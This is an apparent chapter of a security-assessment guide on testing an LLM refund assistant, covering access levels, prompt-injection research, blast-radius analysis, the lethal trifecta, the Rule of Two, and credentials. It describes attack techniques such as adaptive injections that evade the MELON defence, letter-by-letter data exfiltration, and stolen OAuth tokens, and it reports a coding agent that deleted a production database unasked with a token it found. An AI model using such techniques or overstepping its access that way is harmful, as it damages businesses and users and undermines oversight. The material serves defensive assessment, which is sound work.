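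For the shop, someone with authority over both the mailbox and the customer database should sign. The support team's manager may have authority over only one of them.

The table omits the shop's customers because asking 40,000 people for permission would be impractical, and invented records make it unnecessary. The assessor can also write a courier's status message directly into the test database, so nothing needs to go through the courier's system.

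With the mocks and the copied mailbox in place, the test reaches only the shop's own systems, the model provider and any cloud platform between them. If the shop still wants to know how the payment company would treat a suspicious refund, it can ask that company to consent to a single small one, on an order the assessor has placed and paid for.

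## How much the assessor is allowed to see (from 2024)

Once the other companies have agreed to the test, the shop has to decide what to show the assessor. It could hand over only a customer's login, or it could open its code repository. Testers of ordinary software already called these extremes black-box and white-box testing, with grey-box testing in between. For an LLM application, it helps to define each label by listing what the shop hands over.

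| Item | What it tells the assessor | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer accounts and the support address | How the assistant answers tickets and emails | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System prompt | Which refund rules the model has in front of it | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tool definitions | The names, descriptions and arguments of the five tools | No | Yes | Yes |
| Retrieval settings | Which help articles a search can return, and how much of each | No | Yes | Yes |
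| Traces of tool calls | Which calls the model made, with what arguments and results | No | Yes | Yes |
| Source code and permissions | What the application checks before it runs a call, and what the service account can reach | No | No | Yes |
| Model weights | How the model computes its output | No | No | Only if the shop runs the model itself |

"Grey-box" can mean any selection from the middle rows, so two firms that quote for a grey-box test may expect to see different things.

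The last row is the confusing one. The refund assistant runs on a hosted model, so the shop has no weights to give the assessor. An assessor who read all the shop's code could still only send the model text and read its replies, which makes the application white-box but the model black-box.

Other writers would label the same arrangement differently. In the terms of *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), it is black-box access plus "outside-the-box" access, which covers source code, documentation, deployment details and other information from around the model. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) treats a company that deploys someone else's model as the typical grey-box investigator. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes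 three levels in which access to the model and information about it increase together. The shop doesn't fit on that scale, because it can give full information about its application and almost none about the model. A scope that lists each item the assessor may see avoids having to choose a label.

### The argument against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues were writing about outside audits of models. At the time, the public record showed developers of leading models giving auditors little more than the ability to send queries. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside access is still often limited to this and depends on the developer's discretion. Several of the objections that Casper and colleagues raise apply to the refund assistant with hardly any change:

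- Nobody can try every input. A finite number of queries can show that a failure exists, but can't rule one out without further assumptions.
- The auditor can't study the parts separately. A filter on the model's output, for example, looks from outside like part of the model. In the shop's case, an assessor in the chat window can't tell whether the model ignored the toaster buyer's email or the refund code rejected the call.
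- The results depend on which queries the auditor thinks of.
- A successful query says little about how to repair the fault.
- Code, documentation and earlier test results save the auditor time and help in choosing what to test next.

These points are, if anything, stronger for applications. A programmer can read the code behind `issue_refund` and work out what it will do with any order number, but nobody can yet do that with the weights of a large model. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that scaling up such analysis is an open challenge.

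The rest of their case concerns techniques that need the model's weights, such as examining its internal activations, retraining it to bring out hidden abilities, and using gradients to write attacks. (A gradient measures how a small change to the input would change the output.) This part applies less well to the shop, which can't supply the weights, and newer evidence suggests that gradients may not help much with prompt injection.

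*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) compares two automatic ways of writing injections. GCG uses gradients, which require access to the model's weights, to pick strings of odd-looking tokens to place around the attacker's instruction. TAP doesn't need the weights and instead has a second LLM write attacks in ordinary language, keep the most promising ones and revise them. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, the best version of TAP succeeded in 45.2% of attempts and the best version of GCG in 24.1%. In a smaller comparison, replacing GCG's gradients with random choices gave a success rate of about 33%, compared with about 25% for the original.

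The comparison covers one gradient method, run with modest compute on one small model, while TAP used the much stronger GPT-5 to write its attacks. It weakens the argument that assessors without the weights will miss the best injections, but it doesn't show that weights are useless to them.

Another model's weights are a poor substitute for the target's own. Fewer than 2% of the GCG attacks that had worked on Qwen3-4B succeeded when Hofer and colleagues tried them on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

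### Does inside knowledge make attacks work better?

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave an early answer in *AgentDojo*, the benchmark researchers later used to test CaMeL. It pairs 97 tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases. The standard attack is a message asking the agent to do something else first. The team varied how that message addressed GPT-4o and its user.

| What the message assumed | Attack success rate |
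|---|---|
| No names, just "the model" and "the user" | 45.8% |
| Correct names for both | 47.7% |
| Wrong name for the user | 23.2% |
| Wrong name for the model | 23.7% |

Knowing the names raised the attack's success rate by about two percentage points, while a wrong guess cut it in half. These figures are from 2024, for a model that providers have long since surpassed. An assessor without inside information is still better off leaving a detail out than guessing it, because a wrong guess may lead them to report that the assistant is safer than it is.

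Hofer and colleagues varied whether attackers knew exactly which task the user would set and what data the agent would find. Attackers without that knowledge had to write one attack to cover many tasks. The knowledge made almost no difference to TAP's success rate, which was 44.6% with it and 45.2% without it on Qwen3-4B, and 4.5% and 4.7% on GPT-5. So the toaster buyer probably loses little by not knowing whose ticket will be open when the assistant reads his email. He does need some idea of what the assistant is for, though, because the general attacks' success rate on GPT-5 fell to zero on travel booking, a type of task they hadn't been tuned on.

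*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of attackers who adapt. It tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers revised their attacks based on the results of earlier attempts and reached success rates above 90% against most of the 12.

They also measured how much it helped an attacker to know how one defence, MELON, worked. MELON runs the agent twice, replacing the user's request the second time with a request to summarise the tool results. If the same tool calls appear in both runs, the text in the tool results must have caused them, and MELON raises an alarm. An automated attacker that knew nothing about this method succeeded in 76% of cases on the model Llama-3.3-70B. An attacker given the full details soon added a line telling the agent to ignore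 the injected instruction if it was only summarising, and succeeded in 95%.

Persistence helped the attacker even more than knowledge did. Against GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, the benchmark's stock attack never worked, while the automated attacker succeeded in 75% of cases when allowed up to 800 tries at each.

*The Model Knows Better* (2026) tests a defence for groups of medical agents. Attacks designed with knowledge of the defence succeeded in 3–14% of cases, while an attacker who knew nothing of it, but could see the final answers and try again, succeeded in 27–35%. The gap probably reflects the retries and not the missing knowledge, because the second attacker was also far more successful when there was no defence (54–84%, compared with 19–52%).

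Seeing the agent's tool calls can also help an assessor find attacks that work. In *VeriGrey*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) built a testing program that logs these calls. If an attack fails but produces a new sequence of calls, the program keeps the attack and works on it further. With GPT-4.1 as the model and up to 100 runs per user task, it achieved 70.7% of the attackers' goals on AgentDojo. The team's own black-box program, built for comparison, achieved 37.7%.

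The logs explain only part of that gap, because the new program was also better at making an attack look like part of the user's task. When Zhang, Kang and colleagues switched off the feedback from tool calls and kept everything else, the overall success rate fell to 59.6%, so the logs added about 11 points. For the hardest goals, which tend to need several calls in a row, they doubled the success rate from 21.6% to 43.3%. Sharing the logs would be worthwhile for the shop, since it could do so in an afternoon.

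In this literature, "black-box" usually describes the model and not the application. Hofer and colleagues call TAP a black-box attack, but their attackers knew the agent's prompts and tool definitions, and TAP received the agent's tool calls after every attempt. In a contest run by Nasr and colleagues, more than 500 people attacked agents without being told about any defences. Together they beat every challenge, but they could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls. The shop's customers can see none of this. Both were grey-box attacks on the application according to the table at the start of this section, and an outsider would probably need more attempts to do as well.

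Attackers who can see little of a system can still succeed. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) hid the defending model's reasoning from the attacker in its main tests and concluded that prompt injection is not solved. In one smaller experiment, an attacking model limited to 25 queries found working injections for 6 of 80 scenarios against Gemini Flash 3.6 with the provider's external defences switched on.

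The kind of attacker the shop's assessor should use depends on the claim being tested. *DefenseComposer* (2026) uses fixed attacks to compare sets of defences, and attackers who know the defences to test whether a set is robust. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) is stricter, and judges any claim of robustness by the attacker who knows the defence. If the shop wants to say that its assistant resists hostile email, the assessor needs to know which defences are supposed to stop those attacks.

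### Flaws that prompting would hardly reveal

All of these experiments tested whether text could mislead a model, but the code around the model also has flaws. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, studied that code in OpenClaw, an agent that runs on its user's computer with access to files, passwords and the command line. They collected all 602 security advisories published for the project between 31 January and 15 May 2026, and kept the 446 whose vulnerable code they could recover and scan with their tools. They used STRIDE to sort the flaws into five categories.

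| Category | Example | Would prompting reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt handling | Outside text enters the prompt or memory as if it were trusted | Probably, if the tester can write to that source |
| Tool and skill execution | The agent builds a shell command from unchecked text | Sometimes, if the model can be led to supply the right text |
| Permission and isolation | A tool follows a link out of the folder it should stay in | Rarely |
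| Network and communication | A password ends up in a log or an error message | Rarely, since the tester can't see the logs |
| Authentication and authorization | The program accepts a request without checking who sent it | Rarely, since the request may never reach the model |

The last column is an inference from how each flaw works, because Zhang, Li and colleagues didn't try to find the same flaws by prompting. They give three cases that they say an attacker could exploit without anything appearing in the model's prompt: a message header that the agent logs, a folder name, and a web address in an error message. The folder name is an odd example, since the program copies it into the system prompt, but a tester typing into a chat window would still be unlikely to think of renaming a folder.

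The team then used the 229 older advisories to write search rules for two code scanners, Semgrep and CodeQL, and tested the rules on the 217 newer advisories. With their standard rules, Semgrep flagged 21.7% of the newer advisories and CodeQL flagged 13.8%. Adding the new rules raised these figures to 66.8% and 75.1%. The scoring was generous, because any warning in a file that the developers later repaired counted as a hit.

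When the team scanned the whole current program, each scanner produced more than 3,400 warnings. Of the 50 that the researchers checked by hand, only six were real. An assessor who has to read thousands of false alarms saves no time by having the source code.

The scanners also did badly on mistakes that depend on what the owner intended. The refund assistant has such a flaw, because its code refunds any order up to $200, which looks correct unless the reader knows that customers should get refunds only on their own orders. The shop should therefore give the assessor its refund policy and an hour of a developer's time along with the code.

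This study covers only the disclosed flaws in one product, so it can't show how common such flaws are elsewhere. The refund assistant has no command line, so it would avoid many of them, but it does have code that builds prompts, runs tools and writes logs. Mellafe Zuvic also read source code to find the missing argument checks in three popular toolkits.

### The case for testing with only a customer's view

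Black-box testing has real advantages. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls it the minimum for an informative audit, partly because the results are faithful to how the system behaves in practice. Code can mislead on this point. The shop's repository might contain an email filter that someone switched off last spring, and an assessor who only read the code would give the shop credit for it. (For the same reason, the isolated copy used in a test has to match the live settings.)

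An assessor who has read the shop's system prompt can still be a realistic stand-in for an attacker, because a stranger may be able to extract the prompt and a former employee could remember it. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that kept adapting its questions to extract secrets from three models with their default safety settings on. It extracted every secret from all three, within 10 rounds for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 and after longer for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The only defence that held was ordinary code that checked each response before it reached the user, which let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

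The assessor can test how much hiding the system prompt protects the shop. They write 50 hostile emails before reading the prompt and another 50 after, and give each email the same number of attempts. If both sets succeed equally often, hiding the prompt isn't protecting the shop. If the second set succeeds much more often, the shop may be relying on something an attacker could learn, although practice could explain some of the improvement.

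Beyond that, the client in a black-box test is mostly paying for guesswork. Suppose the assessor spends four days of a ten-day test working out which tools the shop's application has, what arguments they take and how large a refund can be. The shop's developers could have sent all of this in one email. Some facts are especially slow to discover from outside. To learn by experiment that `issue_refund` has no daily cap, the assessor would have to keep issuing refunds for at least a day, but could find out in minutes by reading the code. The assessor already has less time than a real attacker, and withholding information for the sake of realism adds to that disadvantage.

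A sensible compromise is to start with about a day of testing from a customer's view, including the first 50 emails, and then give the assessor everything else.

### What the assessor could conclude about the refund assistant

If the assessor sends 300 variations of the toaster email, the meaning of the results depends on what else the assessor can see. Each row of this table adds to the one above it.

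| Access | If an email gets a refund | If no email gets a refund |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's view | The attack works, for reasons unknown | These 300 emails failed, for reasons unknown |
| Prompt, tool definitions, retrieval settings and traces | Which text the model had read, and which arguments it then filled in | Whether the assistant read the emails, and whether the model attempted any refunds |
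| Source code and permissions | Which check is missing, and which other tools lack it | Whether the code would have stopped the refund anyway |
| Model weights | Perhaps some evidence of why the model obeyed | Still no guarantee about the next email |

An assessor who has only a customer's view and sees 300 emails fail can infer that the success rate for emails like these is probably below about 1%, since at that rate 300 independent attempts would all fail only 5% of the time. A cleverer email might still get through, and the spam filter might have caught all 300 before the assistant read any of them. Nasr and colleagues point out that when attacks fail, the test has only failed to prove that the defence is broken.

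Traces would let the assessor tell the possible explanations apart. If the assistant never fetched the emails, the test provides no evidence about the model. If the model read them and attempted 40 refunds that the code refused, the model is easy to fool but the shop's check works.

The assessor can draw conclusions about emails nobody has written yet only by reading the source code. If every route to the payment system checks that the order belongs to the customer on the ticket, using data the model can't change, then no email can trigger a refund on the toaster buyer's order while someone else's ticket is open. If any route lacks this check, the assessor should report a flaw even though all 300 emails failed.

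Evidence from an incident would be divided in a similar way. Dehghantanha and Homayoun imagine a financial adviser's assistant that starts recommending a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorized transaction. The firm can compare its logs, prompts and stored documents, and replay events on the parts it controls. The model provider can look for poisoned training data. A regulator with only the outputs has to infer a cause from the assistant's behaviour, with much less confidence. The shop's assessor would be in the firm's position at best, and could trace a bad refund to a particular email but not explain why the model followed its instructions.

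## What a hijacked agent could do with its tools and credentials (from 2025)

An assessor who can see the refund assistant's code and permissions can work out the most harm an attacker could do by hijacking it, which security engineers call the blast radius. The assessor assumes that an attack has already succeeded and that the model now produces any tool call the attacker wants, so the result doesn't depend on how often attacks succeed.

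### Working out the blast radius

The analyst needs only the tool list, the permissions and some idea of how closely people watch the system.

1. Assume that the model obeys the attacker until someone stops it.
2. For each tool, record the action, the objects its credential reaches, the rate limit, whether the shop can reverse the action, and how long the shop would take to notice it.
3. Multiply the harm from one call by the number of calls the limits allow in that time.
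4. Note which software enforces each limit.
5. Look for pairs of tools that are harmless alone but harmful together.

A tool's credential can grant much more access than the tool needs. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management(AARM)* (2026) gives the example of a calendar tool whose credential has full administrator rights over a company's Google Workspace, including its email and files. If the tool's code offers only calendar functions, a hijacked model may not be able to use the other rights, but anyone who steals the credential can. The analyst should record both what the tool's code allows and what its credential allows.

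Suppose nobody at the shop watches the refund assistant between midnight and 8 a.m.

| Tool | Objects within reach | Rate limit | Can the shop reverse it? | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `read_inbox` | Every email in the support mailbox | None | Not once the text has left the shop | Unknown, because reading does no visible damage |
| `search_articles` | Every help article | None | Nothing to reverse if the articles are public | Unimportant |
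| `lookup_order` | All 40,000 customer records | None | Not once the data have left the shop | Unknown, because reading does no visible damage |
| `issue_refund` | Any order, up to $200 per call | 60 calls an hour, no daily cap | Only if the customer or payment company cooperates | Up to 8 hours |
| `send_email` | Any email address | None | No | Until a recipient complains |

In the refund row, a hijacked agent could issue $200 × 60 calls an hour × 8 unattended hours = $96,000 in refunds. A daily cap of $1,000 would limit the loss to $1,000, while halving the limit per call would still leave $48,000 at risk. A cap that resets at midnight is safe here only because the unattended hours start then. If they started at 11 p.m., an attacker could use two days' caps in one night, so it is better to apply the cap to refunds over the previous 24 hours.

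The shop could lose the $96,000, but an attacker may gain far less. If refunds go back to the card that paid, the toaster buyer profits only from refunds on his own orders, though that wouldn't deter someone who just wanted to hurt the shop.

A cap can also delay legitimate refunds. The assistant handles 300 tickets a day, and $1,000 covers only 25 refunds of $40, so an employee would have to approve the rest. A hostile email could use up the cap early in the day and leave honest customers waiting. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) discusses the same weakness in its own budget for agents and classes it as an attack on availability, which is the lesser harm here.

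### Tools that are dangerous together

The refund assistant's five tools make ten pairs, few enough to go through by hand. These are the worst:

- `lookup_order` and `send_email` could together send customers' details to a stranger.
- `read_inbox` and `send_email` could forward private mail, including any password reset links that reach the support address.
- `issue_refund` and `send_email` could pay a customer by surprise, then tell her that the refund was a mistake and that she should return the money to the attacker's account. The request would come from the shop's real address.

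Access control usually checks each action separately, so both halves of such an attack can be allowed. The shop could prevent the first two by restricting `send_email` to the address on file for the ticket's customer. That would not prevent the refund scam, because the victim is a real customer. Preventing it would require a fixed message template or a human check.

Checking pairs of tools by hand becomes impractical as the number of tools grows. According to Parkinson and colleagues, a coding assistant connected to GitHub with a common type of token can use about 40 tools, which make 780 pairs. Analysts therefore label each tool by a few dangerous properties and look for combinations of those properties.

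### The lethal trifecta

The best-known set of labels comes from Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. He warned that an attacker can steal data from any agent that has all three of these:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out.

A single connector can supply all of them. The GitHub connector could read public issues written by strangers, read private code repositories, and publish the repositories' contents in a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code).

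Willison recommends removing at least one of the three. He distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying until one gets through. The agent's ability to send data out is usually the easiest to remove. OpenAI took this approach in June 2026 with Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that limits ChatGPT's outgoing network requests. Even with the setting on, hostile text can still reach the model and make its answers wrong.

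The routes by which an agent can leak data can be hard to find, though. An analyst who labeled Claude's page-fetching tool "read-only", for example, would have missed one. Anthropic let the tool open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that appeared on a page it had already fetched. Willison describes how Ayush Paul got around this in July 2026 with a site that had a separate link for each letter. Claude spelled out its user's name, home city and employer by following the links one at a time. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages.

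The refund assistant has all three elements of the trifecta. But the trifecta covers only data theft, and an attacker could repeatedly trigger refunds without taking any data from the shop.

### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published in October, covers more kinds of harm. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session:

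- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should act only under supervision, such as human approval. "Change state" includes deleting a file or paying a refund. Meta borrowed the form of the rule from the Chromium browser project. Willison (2025) explains in *The Rule Of 2* that Chromium's developers have been told since 2019 to combine at most two of untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

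The refund assistant has properties A, B and C, and the shop can't drop A because the assistant's job is to read strangers' messages. Meta's closest example is a travel assistant that reads the web and has its user's private details. It keeps A and B, but restricts C by asking a person to confirm every booking or payment and by refusing to open web addresses it has constructed itself. Similarly, the shop could have an employee confirm refunds and restrict the `send_email` tool to writing to the ticket's customer.

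Both rules leave some harms out.

| Harm | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's email gets customer records sent out | Covered | Covered |
| A stranger's email triggers refunds | Not covered | Covered, since the payment system is sensitive |
| A web page makes an agent without private data send spam | Not covered | Not covered, since the agent has only A and C |
| An agent deletes a database by mistake, with no attacker | Not covered | Not covered, since the agent needs only B and C |
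| Hostile text makes the agent give a customer wrong advice | Not covered | Not covered, since A alone is enough |

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed Meta's Rule of Two because it covered more than data theft. He soon added a correction, pointing out that Meta's diagram marked the combination of A (reading untrusted text) and C (changing things) as safe, although an agent that does both may do harm without access to private data. He also noted that an exception for that pair would make the rule less simple.

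Meta lists agent mistakes, excessive privileges and misinformation among the problems its rule doesn't solve. Yet one of its examples is a coding agent with B and C that changes production systems with as little human intervention as possible. Filtering the agent's inputs protects those systems from hostile text but not from the agent's own mistakes.

Meta lets an agent change configuration partway through a session, such as by browsing the web first and then turning off communication before it opens internal systems. Parkinson and colleagues would not allow this, because in their design a session keeps every property it has ever had, even after the agent gives up the permission. Their rule is stricter than necessary if communication really stays off, but it is easier to enforce. They also point out that a new session doesn't help if it picks up the same properties again. For example, each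 of the shop's tickets starts with a fresh context window, but the toaster buyer's email is still in the mailbox.

### What different credentials do to the blast radius

Labels show which harms are possible, but how large those harms can be depends largely on the agent's credentials. An agent can get its authority from its own identity, such as the shop's service account, or from a user who delegates some of her authority to it. A delegated credential is a key or token that lets an agent act with the rights of a user or a service.

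Many such tokens use OAuth, a standard that lets a person give one program access to another service without sharing a password. An OAuth scope is a permission attached to the token and is unrelated to the scope of a test.

| Arrangement | How it works | Effect on the refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | Every ticket uses the same login | All 40,000 records are within reach, and the log names only the assistant |
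| Customer's own token | The assistant uses the rights of the customer who logged in | One customer's record is within reach, but the log may not show whether she or the assistant acted |
| OAuth scopes | The token lists the kinds of action it permits | A read-only token can't pay refunds but may still open every record |
| Token exchange | The application trades the customer's token for one that names both her and the assistant | One record is within reach, and the log shows who acted for whom |
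| Expiry | The token stops working after a set time | Someone who steals it has less time to use it |
| Revocation | Someone cancels the token early | The harm stops after the shop notices and the cancellation takes effect |

Scopes are useful for separating jobs. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a reporting agent can read data and run analyses, another agent can also write and export data, and only a human administrator can change the configuration. But a scope such as "read data" often doesn't limit whose data the agent can read, so the shop could give `lookup_order` a read-only scope and still leave 40,000 records exposed.

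To reduce that number to one, the shop needs a token that works only for the ticket's customer. The shop's software can get this token when she logs in, which follows AWS's advice to send the logged-in customer's identity with every request. Someone who only sends an email hasn't logged in, so the shop would have to ask them to log in before the assistant could look anything up.

Each hijacked ticket could expose one customer's record. If tickets arrived evenly around the clock, 100 would come in during the eight unattended hours, and a single hostile email could expose 100 customers if the assistant read it while handling every ticket. The shop should therefore also restrict `read_inbox` to messages that belong to the ticket. A customer's token can't authorize refunds, because customers have no right to issue refunds to themselves, so `issue_refund` still needs the shop's authority, the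 cap, and a check on each call.

### Permissions that expire

A short lifetime limits what a stolen or misused credential can do. Parkinson and colleagues propose a more elaborate version called elastic least privilege. An agent starts with a small set of permissions and can borrow more for a limited time, up to a maximum its owner has set. Each loan uses up a budget that refills slowly, and powerful permissions cost more. Trusted software outside the model keeps the budget and takes permissions back when it reaches zero. If the owner approves no extra budget, then over any period of $T$ minutes

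$$\sum_i w_i h_i \le B + rT$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of borrowed permission $i$, $h_i$ is the number of minutes the agent holds it, $B$ is the budget at the start and $r$ is the refill per minute. In their example, the budget holds 600 units and refills at 5 a minute, and permission to read one code repository has a weight of 1. Over eight hours, the right-hand side is at most 600 + 5 × 480 = 3,000. A hijacked agent could therefore hold an average of about six borrowed read permissions at a time.

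Even if an agent holds permissions only briefly, it can copy a repository in seconds. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that limiting exposure doesn't necessarily limit harm. They recommend banning irreversible actions or requiring approval for each use. A daily refund cap is cruder, but it directly limits the money lost.

A simulated attack illustrates the design. In it, a hostile GitHub issue tells an agent to publish its user's private code. The agent got read access to eight repositories for 11 to 18 minutes each, but it published nothing because a fixed rule, modeled on the Rule of Two, blocked the pull request. The numbers were chosen to show how the design behaves, so the simulation isn't evidence of how well it would work in practice.

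Revocation also takes time to take effect, since some systems cache a token's permissions and requests already under way may still finish. The assessor can measure the delay by revoking a test token during a series of harmless lookups and recording when the last one succeeds.

### Agent identity in 2026

Industry guidance recommends giving each agent its own identity with specific permissions, but Parkinson and colleagues say this is often hard for general-purpose agents because their tasks vary so much. The technical proposals mostly build on standards already used for people and ordinary programs. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) describes proposals to extend OAuth and OpenID Connect, a related login standard, with credentials for agents and a record of each step in a chain of delegation. It also mentions a proposed Agent Identity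 Protocol, whose author had found many servers that didn't authenticate callers.

The servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data sources. The same study cites earlier research showing that MCP servers commonly save an authorization and reuse it for later calls, whoever makes them. That could undo the benefit of a customer's token, because the server might answer one customer's ticket with another customer's rights. To test whether a connector tracks identity correctly, the assessor can open tickets for two invented customers, one after the other, and look for the first customer's orders in the second ticket.

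### How common excess permission is

Excess permission seems to be very common, though each study measures something different. Parkinson and colleagues cite a finding that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows had more permission than they needed. Workflows are automated scripts, and most are not agents, but agents often run on the same accounts and are given permissions in the same way.

*SkillScope* (2026) studied agents more directly, examining 68,312 skills (packages of instructions and code that an agent can load) and confirming excess privilege in 6,590, about 10%. The much lower figure doesn't mean that agents are safer, since the study counted unnecessary actions in individual skills, not unused permissions on whole accounts. *MCP-38* (2026) warns that someone who manipulates an agent gains the combined abilities of all its tools, and that permissions tend to accumulate because new features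 request more and nobody removes those of old features.

People also remove restrictions from agents they use every day. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, as of June, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had written a rule that let the agent run some commands without asking. Most of those rules were broad enough to permit practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off.

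Models often choose a more powerful tool when a weaker one would do. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested this with simulated tools. Across 544 scenarios, 6 of 11 agents chose unnecessarily privileged tools over 30% of the time.

A follow-up, *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), tried labeling each tool with its privilege level. This reduced unnecessary choices of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, but most models tried the weaker tools first and then moved on to the powerful one. Adding an instruction to use the least privilege worked better, and in the best case raised the share of tasks completed without a risky tool from 18.8% to 51.1%. Even then, the agent used a risky tool or failed in almost half its tasks, so the shop should remove tools the assistant doesn't need.

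Agents can also send too much data through tools they are supposed to use. *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) gave three models 20 everyday tasks and found unnecessary private details in 81–88% of tool calls. For example, a weather service received the name of a cancer hospital when it needed only the city. The sample is small, and the models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better. The analyst should still ask what data each tool's operator receives in normal use.

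### The stolen Salesloft Drift tokens

In August 2025, attackers used an AI agent's credentials without needing to fool its model. Customers of Drift, a sales chat agent from Salesloft, had connected it to their Salesforce databases with OAuth tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers used stolen tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies between 8 and 18 August. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

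The thieves first counted the records of each type, including support cases, then exported them and searched for more credentials, such as passwords and cloud access keys. The refund assistant's mailbox could be just as useful to a thief if customers or employees have ever emailed passwords to it, so its contents belong in the blast radius.

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August, 12 days after the earliest known use. Google later found that the thieves had also used tokens for Drift's email connection. The damage there was limited because those tokens gave access only to the few accounts connected to Drift, not to other accounts in the same organisation.

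Short expiry times for access tokens would have offered limited protection, because the thieves also took refresh tokens, which a program uses to get new access tokens when the old ones expire. Someone with a refresh token can keep renewing access until that token expires or the service revokes it.

The analyst should also record which software enforces each limit, because a thief who uses a token directly bypasses the model and every check in the application's code. If the shop's own code enforces the $200 limit and the $1,000 cap, they won't restrict someone who steals the payment key and calls the payment company directly, so $96,000 would no longer be the maximum. The shop should ask whether the payment company can enforce the same limits on the key itself.

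### The PocketOS database

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted a company's production database with no attacker involved. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the deletion to 24 April and identifies the agent as Cursor, reportedly running Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working on a test version of software from PocketOS, which serves car-rental businesses. The database was hosted on Railway, a cloud service.

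In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's account of the incident. The agent found a long-lived Railway token on the user's machine and used it to delete the storage volume, though nobody had told it to delete a database. Railway offered tokens limited to a single project or workspace, but this one gave access to the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make the difference obvious.

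Someone who deleted the same volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the API deleted it immediately. An analyst who tested only the website would have recorded the action as reversible, so the reversibility column has to describe the interface that the agent's credential gives it access to. Railway recovered the data and has since added the 48-hour delay to the API.

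The agent also used a credential that nobody had deliberately given it. For any agent that can read files or run commands, the analyst therefore has to search the machine for keys and include whatever those keys give access to. Willison advises letting coding agents see only credentials for non-production accounts with strict spending limits. The refund assistant can't run commands, so its main risk of this kind is keys in emails.

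Abdelwahab recommends Railway's MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens and has users choose which projects a program may access. His claim that its fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong, because an agent can still misuse a permitted tool on a permitted project. But with this server, the agent would have had access to far less.

Other companies have had similar accidents. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents did damage without an attacker. Cyera sells products that protect against such damage, and a collection of known cases can't show how often agents cause it.

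### How much human approval helps

Both the Rule of Two and many permission systems rely on a person to stop the worst actions. The best evidence on how well people do this comes from Anthropic, which paid 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more other requests.

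In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show that people are careless. The controlled study is better evidence of that, although its testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than a developer whose database was at stake.

Anthropic used these results to support replacing most approvals with an automatic check by a classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Willison accepts that this is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but he wants independent confirmation of how well it resists prompt injection. Apollo Research, an outside company, tested the classifier with attacks designed to get past it, and it still missed 7% of them after Anthropic had strengthened it. The classifier is a useful extra layer, but assessors can't treat it as a firm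 limit when they calculate the blast radius.

Approval is more useful against repeated actions than single ones. Suppose an employee has a 13.6% chance of spotting each fraudulent refund and stops the assistant after catching one. On average, about six refunds would get through first:

$$\frac{1-0.136}{0.136}\approx 6.4$$

At $200 per refund, the expected loss would be about $1,270, close to what the daily cap allows. If the reviewer had only a 5% chance of rejecting each refund, it would be $3,800. A single command to delete a database would have about an 86% chance of being approved. The refund estimate is optimistic, because someone who approves one bad refund without looking will probably approve the next, and a $180 refund for a toaster looks much less alarming than a dangerous command.

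Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users must reject some plans for their quality rather than their safety, but the difference suggests that people review a few substantial decisions more carefully than many small ones.

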